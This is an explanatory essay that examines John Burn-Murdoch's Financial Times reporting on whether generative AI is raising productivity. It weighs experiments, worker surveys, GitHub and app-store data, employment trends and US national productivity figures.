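# John Burn-Murdoch on whether AI is raising productivity

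## John Burn-Murdoch and the question of AI in the productivity figures

John Burn-Murdoch is chief data reporter at the Financial Times and writes its weekly Data Points column. Since 2025 he has written several times about whether generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or computer code on request, is raising productivity. Many people who use it at work report that they get much more done. If enough of them are right, the gain should eventually appear in the output, employment and productivity figures for whole industries and countries, which is where Burn-Murdoch looks for it.

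Burn-Murdoch joined the Financial Times in 2013, and one of his first large projects was on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, he told Walters (2021) in an interview for Eye magazine. His weekly column began in April 2022 (Ahmed, 2022, *FT's Burn-Murdoch to write weekly column*). In October 2025 the paper added The AI Shift, a weekly newsletter on AI and work that he writes with the employment columnist Sarah O'Connor (Roush, 2025, *FT is launching an AI newsletter*). The two had already shared the 2018 Orwell Prize for Exposing Britain's Social Evils. In the newsletter's announcement (InPublishing, *FT launches new weekly newsletter*), Burn-Murdoch said there were strong claims on both sides of the jobs debate and promised readers "the signal amongst the noise". He and O'Connor mark who wrote which passage, which matters because some of the sharper points about productivity are hers.

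The Financial Times pieces that bear most closely on the question are these:

- Spring 2025: a Financial Times column on why AI had not taken more jobs.
- 9 January 2026: *How to AI-proof your job*, a column.
- February 2026: a piece on agentic AI (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision), which Carrigan (2026), in *The productivity gains of agentic AI are starting to show*, quotes without naming its author.
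- 12 March 2026: *Is AI (finally) making us more productive?*, a podcast with O'Connor and the host Soumaya Keynes.
- 23 April 2026: *Will AI widen inequality between workers?*, a newsletter edition on a poll of workers.
- Late April 2026: *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses*, a column.
- Mid-May 2026: *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, a newsletter edition on how to measure the gains.
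- Early June 2026: *How much value is AI really creating?*, a column.

### How he works

Burn-Murdoch usually takes public data, breaks it down in a new way, charts it, and reads the chart alongside new research. For example, his spring 2025 Financial Times column began with a list of exposed occupations, meaning jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI models can do. It built on earlier work by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For each occupation, he compared recent US job numbers with their earlier trend, setting May 2023 at 100. He also checked job numbers elsewhere in computing, publishing and marketing, because an industry-wide slump could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of AI.

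Then he turned to METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers had found that a model's chance of completing a task depends less on how hard the task is for a person than on how long it takes and how "messy" the work around it is. Job counts can show that an occupation is shrinking but not why, and METR's tests suggest a possible reason without showing whether any employer has acted on it. Together they make a better argument than either does alone, but it is still circumstantial.

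In the April 2026 Financial Times column, he also used economic history, comparing occupations during the rise of software and the internet to see which conditions determined whether jobs grew or shrank. In one of his examples, spreadsheets were disastrous for bookkeeping clerks but greatly benefited accountants.

More recently, he has been able to use survey data from a monthly tracker that the polling firm Focaldata runs with the Financial Times (Focaldata, 2026). It covers how workers in Britain and the United States use AI and how much they think it helps. The answers about how much it helps are self-reported gains, meaning workers' own estimates rather than measured differences. They are easy to collect, but both Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor treat them warily.

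As for the charts, he told Walters that the paper tries to put no more information in them than they need.

### Labour productivity

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter, and people usually cite the figure for businesses outside farming.

If a translation bureau's staff work 1,000 hours a month and produce £40,000 worth of translations, its labour productivity is £40 an hour. AI tools that let the same staff produce £50,000 worth in the same hours would raise productivity by 25 per cent, to £50 an hour. But productivity would also reach £50 an hour if the bureau kept selling £40,000 worth of translations and cut the hours to 800, or even if sales fell to £36,000 and hours fell to 720.

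Productivity, the ratio of output to hours worked, can rise when a business grows and keeps its staff, or when it lays people off and its sales fall. The ratio alone doesn't show which has happened. Understanding AI's effect therefore requires looking at output and hours separately, which is one reason Burn-Murdoch's columns on jobs matter to the productivity question. The distinction matters in the national data too. When the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that US productivity had picked up in 2025, he cited both robust output and a downward revision to the number of jobs. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) reproduces the passage.

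A rise in the ratio does not show what caused it either. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer by Sytsma (2025) for the research institute RAND, splits growth in labour productivity into three parts. Labour quality improves when the workforce becomes better educated or more experienced. Capital deepening means more or better equipment for each hour of work. The remainder is total factor productivity, the extra output that firms get from the same inputs, which economists generally treat as the best available proxy for technical progress. A country that builds many data centres can therefore record higher labour productivity through capital deepening before anyone has learned to do a job better with AI. Sytsma warns that a temporary surge in investment can give a misleading signal about the longer run.

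Output is also hard to measure. What a law firm, a hospital or a software company produces is much harder to count than cars leaving a factory, and a tool for language and code should matter most in workplaces like these. Free chatbots barely count towards gross domestic product, however much their users value them. And if statisticians miss an improvement in quality, they will record too much inflation and so too little growth in real output. These problems would tend to hide a gain from AI, but they are not evidence that a hidden gain exists.

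### Three ideas from earlier technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions, as steam power, electricity and computing did. Sytsma thinks generative AI could eventually meet this description, since so much work involves language, analysis or prediction. Much of the benefit of such a technology comes from the products and working methods that people later build around it, so the benefit can be large but slow to arrive. Electric motors were in US factories by the 1890s, three decades before productivity growth picked up.

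The Solow paradox is named after the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had been buying computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth stayed slow. It surged in the United States from the late 1990s to the early 2000s, and most economists now credit information technology. Much of that revival came from retailers that had used computers to change how they moved and stocked goods, according to an Economist article published in Australia by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The precedent is only partly encouraging. Carl Benedikt Frey points out in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that the computer age brought the only burst of fast US productivity growth since the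 slowdown of the 1970s, and that the burst petered out.

The productivity J-curve is one explanation for the delay. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a pattern in which measured productivity stalls or dips while firms reorganise around a new technology, and rises later. Part of the dip is an accounting effect. Say the translation bureau spends 100 of its 1,000 hours rebuilding its procedures around AI instead of translating. The remaining 900 hours bring in £36,000, but the staff still worked 1,000 hours, so measured productivity drops from £40 to £36 an hour. The bureau has gained a valuable new way of working, but this does not count as output because the bureau has not sold it to anyone. If the new procedures later yield £50,000 from 1,000 hours, measured productivity rises to £50 an hour. Sytsma points out that national accountants treat $100 million spent on a factory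 as investment, but record much of a $100 million outlay on an AI model, new processes and retraining as running costs.

The J-curve has a weakness as an argument about the present, because during the dip the aggregate figures look much the same whether or not a boom is coming. A bureau that wasted its 100 hours on useless software would also drop to £36. In a note that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that maybe AI has a J-curve effect, but added "Maybe not".

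### What the two sides point to

By June 2026, Burn-Murdoch thought outright denial of AI's abilities had faded. "The battle is now over exactly how much value it provides," he wrote in his Financial Times column that month.

Sytsma collects the best-known studies that measured gains from AI on particular kinds of work. Customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour, and the newer and less skilled among them 34 per cent more. Management consultants with access to AI finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster, and produced work that assessors rated 40 per cent better. Engineers wrote code up to twice as fast on certain tasks. These studies compare people with and without the tools, so they are much better evidence than a worker's own impression. But they cover a narrow range of work, and other experiments, including one on experienced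 software developers, have had the opposite result.

Economists have disagreed all year about what the aggregate data show. In the same February note, Slok adapted Solow's line, writing that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He found no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large US companies outside the seven technology giants. Brynjolfsson argued the opposite that month. In March the economist Alex Imas changed his position in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*. He had written that the gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but a large upward revision persuaded him that they had begun to appear there.

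Views still differed widely later in the year. In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, published on the Bank of England's staff blog in August, Batten (2026) linked AI adoption to productivity gains across US industries, but judged that it could explain only a small fraction of the national pick-up. For Britain, she found "some indication" of a contribution from AI. In November, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) applied Solow's remark directly to AI in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* and saw very little productivity growth four years after the launch of ChatGPT.

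Surveys of managers fall somewhere in between, and their results conflict. In May, Fortune (2026) reported on a Federal Reserve survey of around 750 executives, who generally said that AI was improving productivity. The gains they reported were larger than the researchers could find in indicators such as company revenue, a gap the researchers attributed to delay. Weitz describes the same gap in a survey of US executives (quite possibly the same survey) and adds that adoption was widespread but shallow. Yet in a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and his co-authors, which the Economist article cites, nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. The executives in that study used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

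### Why both can be right

Much of the conflict arises because the figures measure different things. The experiments measure a task, or at most one occupation inside one firm, while national productivity covers every hour worked in the business economy.

A large gain on one task can translate into a small gain in national productivity. In a hypothetical example, an employee spends eight hours of a 40-hour week writing reports, and AI cuts that to four. She writes reports twice as fast, but saves only 10 per cent of her working hours. If half the firm's staff hold such jobs and the rest do not use AI, the firm saves 5 per cent of its hours. If firms like this one account for a fifth of all hours worked in the country, the national saving is 1 per cent, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year if adoption takes four years. A statistician would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary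 fluctuations and revisions, even though the employee is right that AI has doubled her speed at writing reports.

The calculation is also generous because it assumes that everyone who could benefit uses the tools. Burn-Murdoch made a related point about inequality in the April 2026 Financial Times newsletter. In experiments, AI tends to help weaker workers most and so narrows gaps, while the newspaper's own poll suggested that it might widen them. He thought both results could be right, because the experiments cover single firms and occupations and implicitly assume that everybody adopts AI, whereas the poll covers the whole economy, where adoption is very uneven. He and Madhumita Murgia reported in the Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens* that more than 60 per cent of the best-paid workers used AI daily, against 16 per cent of lower earners. About a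 quarter of British workers and almost a third of American ones used it on any given workday.

The calculation also counts the employee's four saved hours as a gain to the firm, an assumption O'Connor challenged more strongly than her co-author did. She wrote in the May 2026 Financial Times newsletter that organisations and economies are interdependent systems, so the value of one person's work depends on what other people do with it. If reports arrive twice as fast but the manager reads no faster, they pile up on the manager's desk.

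## How gains on single tasks shrink before they become finished products

### Who gains in the experiments

In the April 2026 Financial Times newsletter, Burn-Murdoch based his argument about inequality on experiments with call-centre staff, writers and management consultants. Imas summarises the best-known study of each group.

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm, which introduced an AI assistant in stages. Newer agents improved, but the most skilled barely gained, and the quality of their work sometimes slipped. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases, and randomly chose who could use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and got higher marks from assessors who did not know which texts involved AI. Again, the weaker performers improved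 most. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It helped them with work it could do well, but on tasks beyond its abilities, consultants with it did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that were confidently worded.

These results can fit with the Financial Times poll, in which the best-paid workers used AI most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong consultant produces £120 of work an hour, a weak one £80 and a clerk £50. Both consultants start using AI, which raises the strong one's output by 10 per cent to £132 and the weak one's by 30 per cent to £104. The clerk does not use AI. The gap between the consultants narrows from £40 to £28, but their average output rises from twice the clerk's to 2.36 times the clerk's.

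Unequal access is better supported than the other reason Burn-Murdoch gives, the experiments' focus on single occupations. Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, whose trial Imas also reviews, gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. The better educated outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant, but by only 0.14 with it. AI can therefore narrow gaps between broad groups, not only among colleagues, if everyone has it. In practice, not everyone uses it. Imas cites a BCG survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff, and only 14 per cent of workers in the Financial Times poll said their employer had given them formal training.

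Even equal access to AI does not always help weaker performers catch up. In an experiment with 640 Kenyan small-business owners, Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15 per cent, while weak ones did 8 to 10 per cent worse. One plausible reason is that a support agent gets a suggestion for the problem at hand, whereas an entrepreneur has to choose what to ask and which advice to follow.

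Burn-Murdoch calls the levelling result "consistent", which is a little strong. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, reviewed 45 studies, 26 of which reported who benefited most. Sixteen found that less skilled or less experienced people did, six found that it depended on the measure, and four found that strong performers gained most or that everyone gained equally. Coupé and Wu's preferred estimate of the average gain across all tasks was about 17 per cent, but one correction for researchers' tendency to publish striking results cut that to 7.4 per cent.

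The poll shows who uses AI but doesn't measure whether they produce more with it. O'Connor warned in the same newsletter that well-paid people can use AI heavily and badly. That week the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had told a US court that one of its filings contained several AI "hallucinations", or invented material. Workers' own estimates of their gains also need checking against measured results.

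### What workers think they gain

The best-known check is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, lasting about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

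Burn-Murdoch rounds the slowdown to 20 per cent, which is harmless, but the result is old. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predate the widespread use of AI agents in programming. They were also working on large, mature projects that they knew very well. The estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval for the slowdown of 2 to 39 per cent.

METR tried again from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. In February METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. But METR thinks the figures probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did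 not want to risk doing without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from taking part.

So the 2025 trial is no longer a good guide to whether AI speeds up programmers, but it is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge the effect. Burn-Murdoch uses it mainly to make that point in the May 2026 Financial Times newsletter, although he does not mention the later experiment.

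That newsletter discussed a new survey in which METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about value as well as speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three other questions asked about the value of the work:

- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
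- What fraction of the value you now deliver could you produce if AI tools became unavailable?

Burn-Murdoch reports answers of around 2x. The lowest average, 1.6x, was for the question about fractions. METR's summary uses medians, which range from 1.4x to 2x across the three questions.

AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value, because they use it for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week is unchanged, the academic's speed is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times what it was, measured by the hours needed to reproduce all the work without AI, but the website may have little value. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes the same point about its own estimates for engineers.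 Without AI they would have built less, or built something else, so the time saved is an upper bound on the productivity gain. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven technical staff saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with an AI agent, but the researcher thought their true productivity gain was substantially lower.

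Burn-Murdoch treats even the answers about value as upper bounds, partly because of what METR found when it looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of another two. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. Burn-Murdoch adds that coding-heavy jobs suit AI better than most, so the figures should not be applied to the wider workforce.

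He goes slightly further than METR, which says that averages this high are "not implausible" as estimates of the true gain but suspects that people would give lower answers if they thought for longer. The sample may also be skewed, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. The answers about months and fractions should have matched, since someone who could produce half the value without AI would need two months to do one month's work, but they clearly differed. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

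Burn-Murdoch then answered two of the questions himself. He guessed that without AI he could produce roughly 80 per cent of the value he now delivers. His value multiple is therefore 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25x, or 25 per cent more than he would produce without AI. He also thought that the work he now does in a month would take him about a week longer without AI, which gives much the same answer.

He was less sure about the value of that week. He thought three of its five days were critical to the quality of his work, but the other two went on extras that readers might not have missed. If only the three days count, and a month has 20 working days, the multiple drops to 23 ÷ 20 = 1.15x. This is still one journalist's guess, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which work is judged worth doing. He suspected that his editors and readers valued the pieces he had written without AI just as highly.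 METR wants future surveys to ask managers, and Burn-Murdoch would ask customers too.

### From code to finished software

In software, researchers can avoid these guesses because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. Burn-Murdoch's June column in the Financial Times centred on a study of such records, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). The study tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same week would have been unreliable, because some of those counted as non-users might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

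The table sets each kind of output at 100 without AI. The right-hand column gives the level after a developer has adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | 100 | 1,730 |
| Files created or edited | 100 | 390 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 100 | 280 |
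| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 100 | 250 |
| Projects worked on | 100 | 150 |
| Releases of finished software | 100 | 130 |

The increase Burn-Murdoch reports falls from almost 300 per cent for files to 150 per cent for pull requests and about 30 per cent for releases. He leaves out lines of code, which is sensible because AI agents often write wordier code than people do, which inflates the count.

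Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. Another developer usually reads each pull request, asks for corrections and merges it into the project. Somebody also has to decide when the product is ready. If submissions rise to two and a half times their old level but reviewers' hours stay the same, either the queue grows or each submission gets less attention. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI does not do well.

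The economists express this in a formula. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then rises by a factor of

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra material can make up for scarce human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are about 0.75 for $\theta$ and 0.25 for $\sigma$, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. Doubling the amount of code then raises output at the next stage by 43 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 59 per cent, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more.

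Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it fits the newer tools less well. Agents that work alongside developers raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts, probably because agents help with several stages, whereas autocomplete only helps with typing code. Gains should therefore shrink less if future tools take over more of the reviewing.

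It is also less certain that human review causes all of the shrinkage, because the study did not time any reviewers. Some of the fall may come from what the later rows count. A developer who adds twice as many features to one program is still working on one project, and a single release can contain any number of improvements. The 30 per cent would then understate the gain. It could also overstate the gain if software quality fell, which the researchers could judge only indirectly.

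Another worry is that people adopt new tools just as they are about to get busy. To check for this, the researchers looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool. Their commits settled about 23 per cent higher, compared with 109 per cent for developers who adopted agents that work alongside them, so busy spells cannot explain most of the increase in coding. The evidence on releases is weaker. Releases rose by 29 per cent among adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the estimates for rival agents from GitHub and OpenAI were close to zero. This may be because different kinds of developer chose each tool.

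Burn-Murdoch thinks both sides can claim vindication from the study. A 30 per cent rise in a company's core product is significant, he writes, but far smaller than the change developers see in their daily work. Calling it a company's core product is a bit generous, since the data cover public projects and leave out software that firms build for internal use. He also notes that app releases have increased markedly over the past year but downloads have not, so finished software is not necessarily used.

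### The worker and the organisation

In the May Financial Times newsletter, O'Connor had already questioned the value of Burn-Murdoch's estimate of his own gain, writing that individual productivity "isn't a particularly meaningful metric" for someone inside a company. She argued that a technology that makes one group faster might add nothing to the value the organisation produces, or even reduce it.

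Her evidence was Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which draws on two years of activity records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Developers completed 34 per cent more tasks in the high-use quarters. But the median time pull requests spent in review more than quintupled, and 31 per cent more pull requests went through without review. Bugs per developer rose 54 per cent.

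O'Connor quoted Faros's statement that incidents, meaning failures in software already in use, had tripled. That figure refers to incidents per pull request, which rose by 243 per cent. The monthly number of incidents rose by 58 per cent, a smaller but still serious rise. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Faros found that each developer merged 16 per cent more pull requests, so a 58 per cent rise in incidents should raise incidents per pull request by only about 36 per cent. Different companies may have supplied the data for different measures, since Faros required only six companies for each one.

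The comparison cannot show that AI caused the deterioration either. AI use has grown over time, so a team's high-use quarters will mostly be its recent ones, and other changes over the same period could have contributed. Faros also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, since its report recommends better monitoring and control of how engineers use AI, and the company sells a system for doing both.

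One of the Faros results counts against the strongest version of O'Connor's argument. Developers completed 66 per cent more "epics", the industry's word for large features that take a team several rounds of work. Faros considers this the finding most directly tied to business results. If that is right, a good part of the individual gain reaches the organisation, along with more faults to repair. The releases in the GitHub study suggest the same. O'Connor's claim that a worker's own productivity multiple is a poor guide to the firm's is better supported, and Burn-Murdoch largely agrees with her about that in his June column.

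### What the tools cost

Firms also have to pay for AI, which reduces the value of any gain in output. In the June Financial Times column, Burn-Murdoch reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget in one quarter. Uber planned to move much of its use to cheaper models and keep the most advanced ones for special cases. Burn-Murdoch also cites research on legal work in which open-source agents that occasionally consulted a top model produced better results at much lower cost.

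He acknowledges that a reader could conclude from this that AI's value has been exaggerated, or at least that paying for the latest models is often unnecessary. Uber's overspending shows that its staff used AI more than the company had planned, but it doesn't show what Uber got in return. The legal research is more encouraging for AI than it may first appear, because a firm that can get the same work from a cheaper model keeps more of whatever it gains.

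## What software output, employment and national productivity data show

### Software output

If AI helps programmers finish more software, as the GitHub study suggests, there should be more new software. Judge (2025), a veteran software engineer, argued in *Where's the Shovelware?* that there wasn't. Shovelware is software produced in bulk with little care.

Judge had been an enthusiastic early user of AI coding tools until METR's 2025 trial made him doubt his own impressions, so he began by testing himself. For six weeks he estimated how long each task would take by hand, then tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI on it. AI appeared to slow him down by a median of 21 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and he estimated he would need another four months of records to tell whether AI was helping or hurting. But he was confident it was not doubling his speed, because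 an effect that large would already have been obvious.

Then Judge looked for a rise in the volume of code on GitHub, new iPhone apps and new website registrations. His charts of software releases were "flat at best". Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming useful. Anthropic did not release Claude Code widely until that May. Judge's charts are decent evidence that autocomplete and chatbots had not caused a software boom, but they came too early to test AI agents.

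In February 2026 a Financial Times writer revisited the same three measures and found that all had turned clearly upwards by the end of 2025, around the time coding agents arrived. Carrigan quotes the passage without a byline, so Burn-Murdoch may not have written it, although he has charted app releases himself.

The app figures have since risen much further. Tilley (2026) reported the research firm Sensor Tower's estimates for 2025 and early 2026. The figures for 2016 and the first half of 2026 come from Birchtree's *2026 is on pace for more than 1 million new app* (2026).

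| Period | New apps in Apple's App Store | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 1.1 million | – |
| 2025 | nearly 600,000 | up 30% |
| January–March 2026 | 235,800 | up 84% |
| January–June 2026 | about 560,000 | roughly doubled |

The estimates differ. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* gives growth of 24 per cent for 2025, with most of the acceleration late in the year. Tilley also reports that new apps fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, which would put the 2016 total nearer 900,000 than 1.1 million. The upturn is far too large for these discrepancies to explain, and it extends beyond apps. In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026) says he found Judge's question compelling the previous autumn but changed his mind when he learned that posts announcing new projects on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had more than doubled in a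 year. GitHub has also announced record numbers of commits in 2026.

The surge in new software that Judge found missing has now arrived, but its value is less clear. Apple's store is on course to add about as many new apps this year as it did in 2016, in the middle of a decade of sluggish US productivity growth. Much of the new software may also be work that nobody would have done before. Carrigan, for instance, had AI agents designing an ebook from his blog, a project he had vaguely wanted to do but would never have got round to. He expects a good deal of the new output to be poor, but finds it implausible that most of it is.

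Marcus, in *Slop, productivity, and why the AI-fueled world is going nowhere mighty fast*, took one of Burn-Murdoch's app charts as showing that AI in general produces plenty of output but has little effect on the real world, which is more than a chart of apps can support. Downloads have stayed flat, but people have limited time to spend on their phones, and a new app mostly competes with old ones for that time. Software that a company writes for 20 of its own staff might save them an hour a day without appearing in an app store. The download figures are good evidence that the many new consumer apps have created little value so far, but they provide almost no evidence about software inside firms, where most of a productivity gain would have to come from.

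### Employment

Burn-Murdoch looked for AI's effects in job numbers before he turned to apps. In his spring 2025 Financial Times column, he pointed out that the work of accounting clerks, insurance underwriters, travel agents and legal secretaries overlaps almost entirely with what language models can do. Yet US employment in each of these jobs had stayed within its usual range. The two notable exceptions were writers and software developers, whose numbers had dropped sharply below trend over the previous two years.

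He based his explanation on METR's finding about "messy" work. A travel agent handles several bookings at once, has to react when an airline cancels a flight, and serves customers who change their minds. The AI models of early 2025 did this kind of work badly, even though none of it requires an advanced degree. He argued that writing and programming were unusual because the whole job, not just parts of it, resembled the tidy, self-contained exercises that AI excels at. Both occupations also employ many freelancers, and a company can replace a freelance copywriter with a chatbot without making anyone redundant.

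This account neatly explains why exposure alone predicts job losses so poorly, but parts of it are shaky. METR mainly tested software tasks, and even the messier ones were more orderly than normal office work. Applying the result to travel agents extends it well beyond the work METR measured. Readers who commented on the column also disputed his description of programming, since developers spend much of their time working out with other people what to build.

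Some of those readers suggested instead that developer numbers fell because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then laid people off in 2022 and 2023. Burn-Murdoch had checked for an industry slump and found no sudden downturn in neighbouring jobs. That check works if the whole industry over-hired, but less well if companies over-hired developers in particular, because developer jobs could then fall more than neighbouring jobs even without AI.

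Later evidence on developer jobs is more positive than the column suggested. Researchers at Boston University reported in April 2026 that developer employment had reached a record, and vacancies on the jobs site Indeed have been recovering. But Federal Reserve researchers estimated in the same year that developer employment has grown more slowly than it would have without AI.

These findings are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 developers and would have had 112,000 three years later without AI. If it ends up with 106,000, employment is at a record but 6,000 lower than it would have been. Burn-Murdoch's claim that developer numbers had fallen below trend is therefore better supported than the impression that the occupation is shrinking. The size of the shortfall depends on the trend used, and a trend drawn through a hiring boom will make any return to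 normal look like a shortfall.

The losses also seem to fall mainly on people starting out, which a headcount for a whole occupation can hide. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise describes signs of a disproportionate impact on the youngest workers in exposed jobs. Such a decline can happen without dismissals if companies recruit fewer juniors.

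Burn-Murdoch thought the messiness of their work would protect clerks and assistants, but not for long, because METR had found AI improving steadily at messy and tidy tasks alike. He gave administrative assistants perhaps "a year or two's head start", and that period is now mostly over. In April 2026 he still found that the most exposed occupations were as likely to have grown as shrunk. But there are hints that clerical work is now more vulnerable than technical work. Respondents to *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a survey of US executives, described a shift from routine clerical roles to skilled technical ones, nearly the reverse of what one would expect from his column. The shift is modest so far, since the executives reported only small net effects on employment, with the larger reductions at larger firms.

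The same executives attributed their productivity gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to cutting costs. If they are right, most of the gain is unlikely to show up in employment data. Developers are also too few to change the national figures much by themselves. They make up little more than 1 per cent of American workers, so a 30 per cent rise in their output would add only 0.3 or 0.4 per cent to the national total, or perhaps twice that given their high pay.

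### National productivity

Burn-Murdoch has been more cautious about national productivity than the publicity for one of his podcast appearances implies. The description of the March 2026 Financial Times podcast refers to "unmistakable signs that AI is boosting productivity", but this is the programme's wording, not a quotation from him or O'Connor. Two months later, in his part of the FT's May newsletter, he wrote that there was "remarkably little hard data" on how big a boost AI was providing. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about whether AI helps and the second is about how much. Neither his part of that newsletter nor his June column cites a national productivity figure, and he bases his case there on evidence about workers, developers and firms.

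The podcast's description also links to two Financial Times articles on the national data. OODA Loop's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* reproduces the opening of one, which calls headline growth in Britain and the United States "excitingly strong". The other, by Brynjolfsson, started much of this year's argument.

Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 per cent average of the previous decade. His reasoning, quoted by Slashdot, was that official statisticians had just cut their estimate of 2025 job growth by 403,000, while output had remained strong, growing at a rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter. He concluded that the United States was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase".

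The jobs revision explains less of the improvement in productivity growth than its prominence suggests. The United States has roughly 159 million payroll jobs, so the revision of 403,000 is about 0.25 per cent of the total. If average hours per job did not change, it adds at most a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson's estimate exceeds the old average by 1.3 points, so most of the improvement must come from output.

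That part of the argument looks weaker than it did in February. In a May article for Social Europe, Frey cited an official figure showing that productivity grew at an annualised rate of only 1.8 per cent in the fourth quarter. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. If output had grown at 3.7 per cent, hours would have had to grow at nearly 2 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with weak hiring. The official productivity figure covers only businesses outside farming, not the whole economy, so the figures need not match exactly, but the gap is wide. One poor quarter would not by itself undo a good year, but it does make the fourth quarter an odd choice as evidence of a take-off.

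Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in the question, as a co-founder of Workhelix, a company that helps businesses decide where to use AI. Anyone can check his calculations, because they use public data. His interest matters more for the claim that AI caused the faster productivity growth, which depends much more on judgement.

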